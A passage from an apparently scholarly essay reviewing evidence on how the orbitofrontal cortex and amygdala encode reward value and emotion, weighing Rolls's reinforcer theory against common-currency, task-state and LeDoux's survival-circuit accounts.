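Once the experimenter knows the rate, they can test what each neuron's firing follows. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) describes three types of cell found in and around area 13 in the 2006 experiment. *Offer-value cells* follow the value of one of the two juices on offer, whether or not the monkey takes it. *Chosen-value cells* follow the value of the juice the monkey takes, whichever it is. *Chosen-juice cells* signal only which juice it takes. The table shows what each type would signal at the rate above, with values in units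 of apple juice.

| Offer | Monkey takes | Offer-value cell for grape | Offer-value cell for apple | Chosen-value cell | Chosen-juice cell for grape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grape or 2 apple | grape | 3 | 2 | 3 | on |
| 1 grape or 6 apple | apple | 3 | 6 | 6 | off |
| 2 grape or 2 apple | grape | 6 | 2 | 6 | on |

None of these signals depended on which side of the screen a juice appeared on or which way the monkey moved its eyes to choose it. The cells therefore tracked goods rather than actions, which agrees with Rolls's separation of a reward's value from the actions that obtain it.

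The experiment supports both sides of the argument about a common currency. Rolls would predict the offer-value cells, since each encodes the value of one reward. The chosen-value cells are evidence against his view, because they respond alike to six units of apple juice and two of grape. But comparing two juices is a weak test because both are sweet drinks. A neuron could respond alike to them without encoding the value of food, touch and company on a common scale.

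Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe a harder test by Watson and Platt, in which male macaques gave up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters. OFC neurons tracked the value implied by this trade-off. Wolfram Schultz's laboratory offered monkeys bundles of two juices and found single OFC neurons that responded similarly to bundles the monkey liked equally, even when the amounts of each juice differed. These results are strong evidence that some OFC neurons combine different rewards into one value. Chosen-juice cells in the same region still encode the reward's identity, so the results do not show that the brain discards it.

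### Consistent choices and shifting scales

If the brain uses a common currency, the value it gives a good should not depend on what else is on offer. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad tested this by adding a third juice and offering the three in pairs. Cells that encoded the value of juice B fired the same way whether the alternative was the better juice A or the worse juice C. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai call this *menu invariance* and connect it to consistent choice. Someone whose values stay the same across menus cannot prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because A would have to be worth both more and less than C.

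Padoa-Schioppa and Cai also cite Camille and colleagues, who found that when choosing between combinations of foods, patients with OFC damage made circular choices (A over B, B over C, but C over A) more often than healthy people. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai take this as evidence that the damage disrupts the ability to compute or compare values. The patients may also have just chosen more carelessly, because a person who likes three foods almost equally will sometimes make circular choices by chance.

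Over longer periods, however, the firing rate that corresponds to a given value does change. Offer-value cells undergo *range adaptation*, meaning that they spread the same range of firing rates over whatever values are currently available. They adjust partly from one trial to the next, but full adjustment seems to take at least 10 to 20 trials. This helps a neuron with a limited firing rate represent both small and large values, but it makes firing rates hard to compare between contexts with different ranges of value.

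Suppose an experimenter offers up to five units of each juice. Measured in units of apple, the apple offers are worth 0 to 5 and the grape offers 0 to 15. If each kind of offer-value cell fires at 0 to 20 impulses a second across its own range, one unit of grape, worth 3, produces 4 impulses a second, while two units of apple, worth 2, produce 8. If the higher firing rate determined the choice, the monkey would take the apple even though it prefers the grape. Yet *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that changing the range of offers does not alter monkeys' preferences, and concludes that the decision circuit corrects for the adaptation. The circuit could do this, for example, by giving the grape cells three times as much weight.

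Rolls's common scale is not enough to explain choice, because two sets of neurons can use the same range of firing rates without the same rate representing the same value. Rolls must also assume either that equal rates represent equal value or that a later stage converts one set's rates into the other's scale of value. That conversion would produce something close to a common currency, even if it happened outside the OFC.

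Ballesta and colleagues' experiment suggests that some of the comparison happens inside the OFC. Their monkeys saw two offers one after the other, and on half the trials a very weak current (5 to 15 microamps) passed through the OFC during one of the offers. Current during the second offer made choices less consistent (a₁ fell) but did not change the exchange rate, and current during the first offer did not change consistency. The monkeys were no slower and made no more errors with the current on. Since a monkey can compare the offers only once it has seen both, Ballesta and colleagues conclude that OFC neurons take part in the comparison.

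This is evidence against a strict division in which the OFC supplies values and area 10 chooses between them. It is not conclusive, because the current could have made the second offer's value noisier while the OFC was sending it elsewhere. Ballesta and colleagues would answer that the first offer's value should then have been just as vulnerable, but a brief disturbance to that value might have faded during the wait between offers.

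### One region or one code?

Much of the appeal of the common currency idea came from human brain scans. In their 2024 review, *Representational spaces in orbitofrontal and ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, Moneta, Grossman and Schuck trace the idea partly to Levy and Glimcher, who proposed a "neural common currency" in 2012. A year later, Bartra and colleagues combined 206 imaging studies and found that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and ventral striatum reliably rose with value. In other regions, including the front of the insula, activity rose with value in some studies and fell in others, as might happen if those regions respond to anything exciting, good or bad. General arousal is therefore an unlikely explanation for the ventromedial signal.

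Brain scans often show the value signal nearer the midline than single-neuron recordings do. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai call the discrepancy puzzling, because the areas identified by the two methods have different connections and are only sparsely connected to each other. Scanners also pick up a weak or distorted signal from orbitofrontal areas 11 and 13, so a scan that shows no value signal there is poor evidence that the signal is absent.

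A region can respond to both food and money without using one code for both, because separate groups of neurons for each reward could lie in the same small block of tissue. Pattern analysis can sometimes distinguish these possibilities. Researchers scan people as they expect one reward and train a program to tell high from low value using the pattern of activity across many such blocks. They then test the program on scans of those people expecting another reward. If the program still works, the two rewards share a code, but if it works only for the first, the code is specific to that reward.

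In 2015, Howard, Kahnt and colleagues used visual cues that predicted appetising food odours. Patterns in the OFC coded the value of a particular odour, while patterns in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex generalised from one odour to another. By contrast, Chikazoe and colleagues, who compared pictures with tastes in 2014, found a code for pleasantness in the OFC that was the same for both and even carried over from one person to another. The codes specific to pictures were in the visual part of the temporal lobe, and those specific to taste were in the front of the insula.

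The two results may differ because one experiment studied rewards that people expected and the other studied how pleasant people found stimuli as they experienced them. Someone expecting a smell needs to know which smell is coming, but people can rate pleasantness without considering what the stimulus is. Howard and Kahnt's result fits Rolls's theory well. Chikazoe's result is awkward for the theory in two ways, because it places a general code in the OFC and also places a code for the pleasantness of taste in the insula, which Rolls assigns to Tier 1. He could reply, as he does about other small effects in the insula, that the signal there is too weak to explain how a food loses all its appeal.

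Dang, Antono and colleagues (2024), in *Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex*, tested whether the kind of cue matters when the reward is always the same. They scanned 20 people choosing between two tones, two coloured checkerboards, or one of each. The chance that an option would bring money kept changing, so participants had to keep track of its recent record. They collected about 95% of the available rewards. The outer and rear OFC represented the values of sounds and sights separately, while the ventromedial cortex represented both in the same way.

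In a control task, participants heard and saw the same cues but only followed instructions to keep or switch their choice. The separate codes did not appear there, so they were not just responses to hearing and seeing. Because the reward was always money, the experiment shows that the OFC can distinguish two cues for the same reward, but not whether it can distinguish two rewards. This is relevant to Rolls's claim that different secondary reinforcers produce different emotions even when they predict the same thing. The evidence is mixed, because Shuster and Levy had earlier found codes specific to sound or sight only in sensory areas.

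### A map of the task

All of this assumes the signal is about value. Robert Wilson, Nicolas Schuck, Yael Niv and others have argued that the OFC instead represents where one is in a task, as a map that other parts of the brain, or the OFC itself, can use to work out values. Moneta and colleagues define a *task state* as all the information someone needs to predict the outcome of a decision, including information they can't perceive at that moment.

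In the monkeys' reversal task, the green stimulus looks the same before and after the swap, but it means juice in one state and salt water in the other. An animal that represents only green has to unlearn its value and learn a new one, while an animal that represents "green, while green is good" and "green, while blue is good" as separate states can keep a value for each and only has to work out which state it is in. The neurons from the 1983 recordings that responded to green only while it brought juice would be as consistent with a representation of these states as with a value signal.

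Schuck and colleagues tested the idea in 2016 by showing people overlapping pictures of a face and a house and asking them to judge whether one of the two was old or young. Which one to judge depended on the previous trials, so people could not work it out from the current picture. Patterns in the medial OFC nevertheless showed which hidden state a person was in. The task offered no rewards that differed between states, so a value signal could not easily produce this result. Moneta and colleagues also cite evidence from rats, in which OFC lesions changed how dopamine neurons fired, as expected if the animals had lost track of states they could not see.

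*Hierarchical Brain Networks Active in Approach and Avoidance Goal Pursuit* describes a related proposal by Schoenbaum and colleagues that the OFC calculates values on the spot when an animal has to combine information from several sources, rather than storing values the animal has already learned from experience. This would explain why OFC lesions leave simple learning intact but impair choices after a food loses its value. The monkey has learned that the object leads to peanuts and knows that it is tired of peanuts, but it has never chosen that object while full, so it has to combine the two facts.

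The macaque lesion results fit this part of the account better than the reversal example. Monkeys that lose the map should struggle to reverse between two objects, but those with fibre-sparing lesions do so normally, perhaps because the task is simple enough to do without the map. Oyama and colleagues' five-image task, in which monkeys had to infer values, did depend on areas 11 and 13.

The map account is also incomplete. A map should contain only what a person needs for the task, but Moneta and colleagues report that the region also carries irrelevant information, including the values that options would have had under a different rule.

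### Value and task in the same neurons

That finding comes from a 2023 experiment by Moneta and colleagues that measured value and task state together. People learned the point values of four colours and four directions of movement. They then chose between two moving, coloured stimuli, and a cue told them whether colour or movement counted. The rule changed every four to seven trials.

The researchers examined only the parts of the ventromedial cortex that responded to value, but activity there also showed which rule was in force. A stronger rule signal went with a stronger value signal. The activity also reflected the best value under the wrong rule, and people chose more slowly when that value favoured the other stimulus. People whose rule and value signals were more closely linked were less distracted in this way (r = −0.39). Knowing which rule applied seemed to determine which value guided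 the choice. These findings are correlational, and Rolls counts the area as a decision region rather than as the OFC.

Single neurons also mix the two kinds of information. In one study that Moneta and colleagues describe, monkeys chose between juices that differed in flavour and in how likely they were to arrive, and most OFC neurons responded to both. This need not confuse the regions that receive their signals. Suppose that v is the value of a reward, f is +1 for grape and −1 for apple, and two neurons change their firing as follows:

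neuron 1 = v + f
neuron 2 = v − f

A region that adds the two neurons' responses gets 2v, which reflects only value, and a region that subtracts the second from the first gets 2f, which reflects only flavour. Together the neurons carry both quantities without interference, even though each neuron's response mixes the two. Moneta and colleagues report that the real population came close to this arrangement.

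They propose that any system develops such mixtures when it learns to obtain rewards in a complicated world. Artificial networks trained only by reward develop much the same mixtures. In one that had learned a spatial task, between 10% and 50% of the units were selective for value. But the one comparison they cite between such a network's internal activity and human brain scans found no match in this part of the brain, so the likeness is so far only loose.

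If they are right, a common currency and separate reward signals are partly compatible, because the same neurons could supply a general value to a region that makes choices and a specific one to a region that produces an emotion. Rolls could accept this more easily than a pure currency, but it would change the meaning of his evidence. A neuron that stops firing when a monkey is full might have been signalling value, or a state such as "hungry, with juice on the way", from which another region computes value. The satiety recordings alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, because hunger changes both the value and the state.

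Rolls has moved some way in this direction. In 2025 he described his account of emotion as model-based, citing reversal after a single error. He thinks the brain holds a rule in memory during reversal, and that rule is effectively a task state, though he doesn't call it one.

Rolls's theory may even need a map of the situation to separate anger from sadness, since the difference depends on whether the person can do anything about a lost reward. The loss may be worth the same in both cases, so no value signal, general or specific, could distinguish them. The brain must also represent what the person expected and what they can still do.

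Schuck's results with faces and houses are harder to reconcile with reinforcer theories. If the OFC tracks the steps of a task even when no reward depends on them, activity there doesn't by itself show that a reinforcer has produced an emotion. Rolls could point out that his list of primary reinforcers includes solving intellectual problems, so getting the answer right is a reward. But then almost any task a person tries to do well would count as evidence for the theory.

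## What does the amygdala contribute?

Macaques need the amygdala to update a food's value, and part of the value signal in their OFC depends on it. In people, losing the amygdala can remove almost all fear of outside threats but leaves most other feelings intact. Rolls concludes that the human amygdala mainly drives bodily responses and adds little to felt emotion. The evidence supports this conclusion for most emotions but not for fear.

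### From tame monkeys to specific deficits

In the late 1930s, Heinrich Klüver and Paul Bucy removed both temporal lobes from rhesus monkeys. The monkeys had been wild and aggressive but became tame. They approached snakes, which frighten other monkeys, and put almost anything they found into their mouths, whether or not it was food. They could still see, but they no longer reacted normally to what objects meant to them.

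In 1956 Lawrence Weiskrantz removed the amygdala from monkeys but left most of the temporal lobes in place. These monkeys also became tame, and they were slow to learn to avoid a shock. He suggested that animals without an amygdala have trouble recognising that a stimulus is rewarding or punishing. Rolls later proposed much the same role for the OFC and amygdala together.

Experiments on rats then linked the amygdala to fear in particular. As Barberini, Morrison and colleagues (2012) describe in *Complexity and Competition in Appetitive and Aversive Neural Circuits*, a rat needs a working amygdala to learn and remember to freeze at a tone that signals a shock. Later research extended the amygdala's role to positive emotions.

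The early operations on monkeys probably damaged more than the amygdala. Sanghera, Rolls and Roper-Hall (1979), in *Visual Responses of Neurons in the Dorsolateral Amygdala of the Alert Monkey*, pointed out that removing the temporal lobe might also injure or disconnect nearby neurons. These might include a band of cells just above the amygdala, some of which respond to the sight of food and others to unpleasant objects.

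Excitotoxic lesions, which spare nerve fibres, produced milder and more specific deficits than suction lesions. In 1999 Meunier, Bachevalier and colleagues compared the two methods and found similar emotional changes, but weaker ones after excitotoxic lesions. Málková, Gaffan and Murray (1997) used a task in which the only immediate reward for choosing the right object was a sound associated with food. Suction lesions of the amygdala had impaired this kind of learning, but excitotoxic lesions did not. The excitotoxic lesions did stop monkeys from adjusting their choices when a food lost its value.

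Kalin and colleagues reported in 2001 that monkeys with excitotoxic amygdala lesions were less afraid of a snake but froze as usual when an unfamiliar person stood near the cage. Since fibre-sparing OFC lesions leave fear of snakes normal, the amygdala seems to matter more than the OFC for fear of this unlearned punisher.

### Do amygdala neurons follow value?

Sanghera and colleagues recorded from about 1,750 amygdala neurons in five monkeys and studied 113 that responded to what the monkey saw, most of them in the upper outer part of the amygdala. Of these, 22 fired mainly to food and other rewarding objects, but all 22 had exceptions. Some did not respond to a favourite food, and others also fired to something neutral or unpleasant.

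The researchers then changed the meaning of a stimulus while recording from nine neurons, for example by swapping which stimulus signalled juice and which signalled salt water. Eight neurons did not change their responses. The ninth increased its firing to a striped pattern from 21 to 29 times a second when the pattern came to signal a reward, compared with 52 for the usual reward stimulus. In three other tests, feeding the monkey to fullness had no strong effect on firing.

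Rolls now describes such amygdala neurons as relatively slow to reverse and less clearly affected by satiety than those in the hypothalamus. "Slow" understates the 1979 results, in which most of the neurons did not reverse at all. The satiety result is weak evidence either way, because even if satiety affected half of all amygdala neurons, three tests would find no effect one time in eight.

Paton, Belova and colleagues (2006), in *The primate amygdala represents the positive and negative value of visual stimuli*, reached a very different conclusion. They showed two monkeys new abstract images. After each image and a short gap, the monkeys received a drop of liquid, a puff of air to the face or nothing, depending on the image. The monkeys learned to lick before the liquid and to close their eyes before the puff. The experimenters then swapped the outcomes of the good and bad images without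 warning.

Of the 196 neurons they tested, 100 changed their responses to match an image's new value. Of these, 61 "positive" neurons fired more when an image signalled liquid, and 39 "negative" neurons fired more when it signalled an air puff. The two types were intermixed in the amygdala. The labels describe only how the neurons responded to the images, since 34 of the 61 positive neurons also fired to the air puff itself.

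Paton and colleagues used the same statistical test to find the trial on which a neuron's activity began to change and the trial on which the monkey's behaviour did. This avoids the unequal standards that made neurons and behaviour hard to compare in the OFC experiments. On average, neural activity and behaviour began to change within about one and a half trials of each other. In one recording, a neuron's activity started to change 8 trials after a reversal, while the monkey's blinking changed after 18 trials and its licking after 22.

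| | Sanghera and colleagues | Paton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stimuli | often familiar objects, such as syringes | new abstract images |
| Unpleasant outcome | salt water, avoidable by not licking | air puff, unavoidable |
| When they counted impulses | while the stimulus was in view | while the image was in view and in the gap after it |
| Neurons tested in reversal | 9 | 196 |
| Neurons that changed | at most 1 | 100 |

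The difference is probably not due to chance. If half the neurons in the 1979 experiment had followed value, there would have been only about a 2% chance of finding one or none of them in a sample of nine.

The task probably explains part of the difference. Sanghera's monkeys quickly stopped licking for the stimulus that now brought salt water, but often took 50 or more trials to start licking for the other one. Until they did, they had no direct experience of its new outcome. Paton's monkeys got the outcome on every trial whatever they did. The familiar objects may also have mattered, because a neuron might lose its response to a syringe that has long delivered juice less readily than its response to an image the monkey first saw that day.

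Paton and colleagues also measured at a better time for detecting value signals. While an image was visible, the neurons they recorded carried about equal amounts of information about its identity and its value. After it disappeared, they carried more information about its value. Sanghera and colleagues counted impulses only while the stimulus was visible, when value signals are hardest to separate from identity.

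The difference in location is a weaker explanation. *Primate Amygdala Neurons Simulate Decision Processes of Social Partners* describes a neuron in the lateral nucleus, the outer part of the amygdala, that did follow value. While the recorded monkey watched another monkey choose, the neuron fired strongly to an object that often brought reward, and its response declined after an unannounced reversal. The neuron also tracked the object's value when the recorded monkey later chose for itself.

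The later recordings used far more neurons and a better task, so they are good evidence that many amygdala neurons update when rewards change. They do not show whether monkeys need these neurons for reversal. Izquierdo and Murray (2007) found that monkeys with excitotoxic amygdala lesions reversed normally between two objects, just as monkeys with fibre-sparing OFC lesions do.

### Which region updates first?

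Morrison, Saez and colleagues (2011), in *Different time courses for learning-related changes in amygdala and orbitofrontal cortex*, used the same kind of task to record from the amygdala and OFC at the same time. After a reversal, neurons that preferred images predicting reward updated faster in the OFC, while neurons that preferred images predicting an air puff updated faster in the amygdala.

Barberini and colleagues, who describe the same recordings, report that in both cases the faster region had almost finished changing when the monkeys' behaviour began to change, while the slower region did not finish until many trials later. They suggest that evolution has preserved a system in the amygdala that learns quickly about threats. This is plausible, but a puff of air is a mild threat, and the experiment did not compare it with others.

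Once the monkeys had learned the new outcomes, the OFC distinguished good images from bad ones earlier in each trial than the amygdala did. The direction of influence also seemed to change. During learning, amygdala activity predicted later OFC activity better than the reverse, but after learning, OFC activity was the better predictor. A third region could drive both with different delays, which is also a limitation of Rolls's work on time lags in human scans.

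Rolls argues that the amygdala updates too slowly to compete with the OFC, and cites a later experiment by Saez and colleagues in which OFC neurons updated faster. Recent rewards also affected activity in the OFC but not in the amygdala. However, that experiment compared different amounts of expected reward, so its result agrees with Morrison's finding for neurons that prefer reward and does not contradict the finding that the amygdala updates faster when the neurons prefer signs of punishment.

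In brain scans of macaques, *Contrasting Roles for Orbitofrontal Cortex and Amygdala in Credit Assignment and Learning* (Chau, Sallet and colleagues, 2015) found that activity in the lateral OFC predicted whether a monkey would repeat a rewarded choice and switch after an unrewarded one. The amygdala also carried signals about rewards that were irrelevant to the choice. Activity in the two regions rose and fell together more closely when the monkey switched after a missed reward. The amygdala may therefore register that a reward has come, while the OFC helps link the reward to the choice that produced it.

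### Updating a food's value

The amygdala resembles the OFC more closely in the devaluation test. *The drive to strive* reports that monkeys with excitotoxic amygdala lesions shift their choices away from a devalued food much less than healthy monkeys do, and that this deficit lasts.

Murray and colleagues describe how Wellman and colleagues (2005) temporarily inactivated the amygdala in monkeys to find out when it is needed. When they inactivated it before the monkeys ate their fill of one food, the monkeys later failed to avoid objects that led to that food. Because the drug was still working during the choices, this result alone could mean that the monkeys needed the amygdala while eating, while choosing or both. But when the researchers inactivated it after the meal, the monkeys chose normally. They therefore needed the amygdala to register the food's new value, but not to use that value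 afterwards.

Area 13 of the OFC shows the same pattern, and the amygdala and OFC seem to work together. Baxter and colleagues (2000) damaged the amygdala in one hemisphere and the OFC in the other, and cut the main connections between the hemispheres. Each monkey still had one working amygdala and one working OFC, but the two could no longer exchange signals normally, and the monkeys failed to adjust to the devalued food.

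Other regions do not take over this role even when the amygdala is damaged very early in life. Kazama and Bachevalier (2013) tested five monkeys whose amygdalas were lesioned at one to two weeks of age. At four and six years old, the monkeys learned normally which objects brought food but had great difficulty avoiding objects that led to a devalued food. Monkeys with early lesions of orbitofrontal areas 11 and 13 have a very similar deficit.

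Part of the value signal recorded in the OFC also depends on the amygdala. *Prefrontal cortex interactions with the amygdala in primates* describes recordings from macaque OFC neurons before and after excitotoxic amygdala lesions. Before the lesions, many of these neurons signalled how large a reward to expect. The lesions weakened but did not abolish this signal, and had no such effect in the medial prefrontal cortex.

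This suggests that the macaque amygdala does more than produce reflexes. Rolls links emotion to goal-directed actions but not to habits, and he uses devaluation to tell the two apart. By that test, the amygdala contributes to the actions he links to emotion.

Some researchers give the amygdala an even larger role. *The amygdala and the pursuit of future rewards* reviews evidence that amygdala neurons take part in planning and in choices between rewards. *Dynamic coding and sequential integration of multiple reward attributes by primate amygdala neurons* examines how these neurons use separate cues to a reward's size and probability, and cites recent evidence that the amygdala helps to turn values into choices. Wellman's result shows that monkeys can make at least one kind of value-based choice without the amygdala, choosing a food they are not tired of. But they might need it for harder choices,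 such as weighing a large, unlikely reward against a small, likely one.

### People without an amygdala

S.M., the best-known patient with amygdala damage, lost her amygdala on both sides to Urbach–Wiethe disease, a rare genetic condition. Feinstein and colleagues (2011) tried to frighten her by taking her to an exotic pet shop, walking her through a haunted house and showing her frightening films. She had told them she hated snakes and spiders, but in the shop she held a snake and repeatedly asked to touch more dangerous ones. The haunted house excited her without scaring her, and the films produced little or no fear.

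Her other emotions seemed largely intact, and films meant to evoke them worked. She could recall being frightened as a child, so she probably understood what the researchers were asking. Her reports matched her behaviour, which matters because a patient who only avoided the word "fear" would still have backed away from the snakes.

In 2013 Feinstein and colleagues asked S.M. and a pair of twins with the same disease to take a breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which produces a brief feeling of suffocation. Because research on mice had suggested that the amygdala itself detects carbon dioxide, the researchers expected the patients to react less than other people. Instead, all three panicked, compared with three of 12 healthy volunteers. The patients gasped, tried to get the mask off and described intense fear.

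A person can therefore feel fear without an amygdala. The most natural explanation is that snakes, threatening people and other outside dangers cannot produce fear in S.M., but a signal from inside the body can do so by another route. However, panic and fear may be different emotions. *The Biology of Fear* (Adolphs, 2013) lists a theory that assigns them to separate brain systems. If that theory is correct, the carbon dioxide experiment does not show that S.M. can feel what a snake makes other people feel.

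Everyday moods seem to survive amygdala damage. Anderson and Phelps (2002) asked patients how often and how strongly they felt positive and negative emotions, and their answers did not differ reliably from those of healthy people. Most of the patients had damage on only one side, so the intact amygdala may have been enough. Questionnaires about ordinary days would also be poor at detecting a problem like S.M.'s, because most people seldom meet anything dangerous.

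### Is the human amygdala mainly for bodily responses?

Rolls accepts that the amygdala and OFC have some similar connections in monkeys but argues that the OFC matters more than the amygdala in humans. He points out that amygdala damage has much subtler effects on felt emotion than OFC damage does. Patients without a working amygdala lose some learned bodily reactions to threats, yet report mostly normal feelings. Rolls also regards this as evidence against Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, since feelings seem to persist when bodily signals are abnormal.

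Rolls also relies on his group's analysis of time lags in brain scans, which suggests that the human amygdala receives signals from many parts of the cortex, including areas for hearing, smell and touch, but sends few back. Those it does send go mainly to memory regions around the hippocampus, the tip of the temporal lobe and part of the lateral OFC. He proposes that most of the amygdala's output goes to the brainstem, where it controls freezing, heart rate and similar responses. The OFC has much stronger connections with the rest of the cortex, including language areas, so he considers it the key region for emotions that people can report.

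If this is right, humans differ considerably from macaques, in which the amygdala sends fibres to many parts of the temporal, orbitofrontal and insular cortex, and even to the primary visual cortex. Rolls himself cites evidence that amygdala lesions in macaques change how the temporal cortex responds to facial expressions. The difference could be real, or it could come from comparing fibres in monkeys with estimates from scans in people. The amygdala is small and hard to scan, and a noisy signal may exaggerate how much a region receives relative to how much it sends.

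Hampton and colleagues (2007) scanned two people with damage to the amygdala on both sides while they performed a reversal task. Activity related to expected reward in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex was very different from that in healthy people. This suggests that the human amygdala influences the cortex. Although only two patients were studied, the effect of damage is stronger evidence of influence than a time lag. The results agree with the macaque recordings in which amygdala lesions weakened value signals in the OFC.

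Many researchers still consider the amygdala central to emotion. Šimić, Tkalčić and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Emotions*, say that current theories converge on it as the central emotional structure beneath the cortex, where it constantly evaluates sensory information. They distinguish emotions from feelings, which they define as conscious experiences of emotional activity in the brain. Their view is therefore compatible with much of the patient evidence, because a region can be central to emotion in their sense even if people still have feelings without it.

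Adolphs similarly distinguishes fear from the feeling of being afraid. He defines fear as a state that is caused by threats and in turn causes defensive behaviour and, in some species, the feeling, which is evidence of the state. Brain scans do not settle whether the amygdala is essential to this state. Adolphs describes one analysis of 30 imaging studies in which the amygdala was prominently active during fear, and another of 91 studies that suggested a much more widespread network.

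Joseph LeDoux, whose work on rats did much to link the amygdala with fear, now agrees with Rolls that it contributes little to conscious feeling. But Rolls's definition of emotion does not require a feeling, so preserved feelings are an odd reason for him to give the amygdala a smaller role in emotion. A better reason is that he classes the rats' freezing as a conditioned reflex, not an emotion. That argument does not apply to the monkeys that failed to adjust their choices to a devalued food.

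It does not cover S.M. either. Most people will work to avoid a snake, which makes it a punisher by Rolls's definition, but S.M. approached snakes and wanted to touch them. Snakes had stopped being punishers for her, and Rolls's theory correctly predicts that they would not frighten her. But the disease had not destroyed her OFC, so if the OFC gives snakes their negative value, it could not do so without the amygdala.

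## Are reward and threat circuits emotion circuits?

Joseph LeDoux thinks reward and threat circuits are not emotion circuits. In his view, the circuits that neuroscientists study in animals detect dangers and opportunities and organise responses to them, while an emotion is a conscious feeling that other parts of the brain assemble. Rolls partly agrees, but he uses the word "emotion" for a state that can exist without any feeling. So they disagree partly about what the word means. They also disagree about which brain regions people need to feel an emotion, and evidence from the OFC is relevant to that question.

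### LeDoux's argument

Every animal must defend itself, find energy and nutrients, balance its fluids, control its temperature and reproduce. *Rethinking the Emotional Brain* (LeDoux, 2012) uses the term *survival circuit* for a circuit that detects such a challenge or opportunity and organises the response. The term does not imply that the animal feels anything. Some triggers are innate, such as the smell of a cat for a rat, and others are learned, such as a tone that has come before a shock. An active defence circuit makes the rat freeze, arouses its brain and body, draws its attention to the threat and suppresses eating and mating. LeDoux calls this overall condition a *global organismic state*.

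LeDoux (2022) next argues, in *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, that these circuits can work without awareness. He cites experiments in which researchers showed people threatening stimuli too briefly for them to notice. Their amygdalas and bodies responded, but they reported no fear. He adds that even bacteria move away from harmful chemicals, but not because they are afraid.

He then argues that researchers can describe what "emotional" stimuli do without calling them emotional. In experiments with rats, a single tone can play three roles.

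| Role of the tone | After pairing with food | After pairing with a shock |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger (activates a survival circuit) | a rat that is already full may start to eat | the rat freezes |
| Incentive (changes how much the animal works) | the rat presses a bar for food more | the rat presses for food less, but works more to avoid something unpleasant |
| Reinforcer (supports new learning) | a hungry rat learns to press a bar just to hear the tone | the rat learns a new response that turns the tone off |

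LeDoux criticises Rolls and others who classify emotions by the delivery or removal of reinforcers. He says they start from everyday words for human feelings and use those words to look for mechanisms in the brain. His own list of circuits has none for joy, because the behaviours researchers treat as signs of joy come from several circuits, including those for food, drink and sex.

In 2012 LeDoux proposed that people feel an emotion when a "cognitive workspace" in the prefrontal and parietal cortex combines information and categorises the result. The information includes the stimulus, the active survival circuit, arousal, feedback from the body and memories of similar situations. Language makes the categories finer, and English has more than 30 words for varieties of fear. This account explains why people can fear starvation, a medical diagnosis or losing their job as well as predators, although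 these situations engage different survival circuits or none.

LeDoux now reserves emotion words for feelings, but he explains in *Semantics, Surplus Meaning, and the Science of Fear* that he used to call the amygdala's activity "implicit fear" and the conscious experience "explicit fear". People still credited him with showing how the amygdala produces feelings of fear. He concluded that a technical definition can't displace the ordinary meaning of "fear". He also thinks the confusion has misled drug research, since a drug that makes an animal less defensive may do little for a patient's feeling of anxiety. He sees the same danger in the words "reward" and "motivation".

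*Tonic immobility and phenomenal consciousness in animals* describes Michael Fanselow's opposing definition of fear. He takes fear to be activation of the system that produces defensive behaviour, with subjective experience as only one component, so a freezing rat counts as afraid.

### Why Rolls draws the line at goal-directed action

Rolls accepts that freezing and a racing heart are poor models of emotion, since they need no state between stimulus and response. In *Emotion and decision-making explained*, a reply to commentators on his book, Rolls (2015) argues that goal-directed action does need one. An animal that sees a sign of food may need time to find an action that will get the food. In the meantime, a state in its brain has to represent the goal, possibly for minutes after the sign has gone, and keep the animal trying if the reward does not come at first. Rolls calls this state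 emotional, whether or not the animal feels it.

The OFC evidence fits this account fairly well. Monkeys need areas 11 and 13 to choose objects according to the current value of the food they lead to, and one non-reward neuron kept firing for about ten seconds after a mistake. But a person can keep a goal in mind without emotion, such as remembering for an hour to buy milk and feeling nothing about it. The time gap shows that the animal needs a lasting representation of the goal and its value, which Rolls then defines as an emotion.

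Rolls's argument also leaves open the possibility that the freezing rat has an emotion. Rats will learn to turn off a tone that predicts a shock, so the tone is a punisher by his definition, and the state it produces should count as fear. Rolls could reply that a state counts only while it guides an action towards a goal, and that freezing is not such an action. But that would also rule out some of the best recordings of value neurons as evidence about emotion, because the monkeys received juice or a puff of air whatever they did.

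Rolls also says that LeDoux concentrates on classical conditioning, and on simple stimuli such as tones that can reach the amygdala without passing through the cortex. Human emotions are usually about particular people and objects, which the cortex has to identify first. For example, someone who has learned to dislike a face seen from the front will recognise it in profile. This is a fair criticism of using tone experiments to explain jealousy or grief, but it does not rebut LeDoux's 2012 argument, which includes goal-directed actions among the things survival circuits influence. LeDoux could accept that these actions need a state that represents the goal and still deny that the state is an emotion.

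### Does the objection reach the orbitofrontal evidence?

LeDoux left the OFC out of his 2012 discussion of motivation and referred readers to Rolls. A decade later he included it among the "intermediate" areas in his scheme, along with the lower medial prefrontal cortex, the anterior cingulate and the insula. These areas encode the values of stimuli, signals from the body and information about the self. He thinks the lateral prefrontal cortex must represent this information again to produce the kind of awareness that humans have. He calls this hypothetical and says one could also imagine a theory in which the intermediate areas are enough.

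If he is right, an OFC neuron that stops responding to juice when a monkey is full tracks a value that the monkey may not feel. The monkey experiments measured firing and choices but not feelings, so the objection applies fully to them.

The human evidence is harder to dismiss, because people with OFC damage report that their feelings have changed. LeDoux can explain this as the loss of one ingredient of a feeling. Rolls gives the OFC a larger role. He asks what produces subjective emotion in people if the amygdala does not, a question he calls "LeDoux's conundrum", and answers that the OFC is the key region. LeDoux does offer an alternative, the lateral prefrontal cortex, although Rolls says he does not.

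Patients with frontal damage outside the OFC provide some evidence about whether Rolls or LeDoux is right. In the 2003 surgical study, those whose damage also spared the cingulate reported much less change in their feelings than patients with OFC damage on both sides. In the 2004 questionnaire study, patients with damage outside the OFC reported no more anger than healthy people. These results favour Rolls only modestly, because the patients had lost different parts of the frontal lobe, often on only one side, and enough lateral prefrontal cortex may have remained to support normal feelings. LeDoux's theory also implies that a large lateral lesion would affect conscious experience in general, which a questionnaire about changes in particular emotions could miss.

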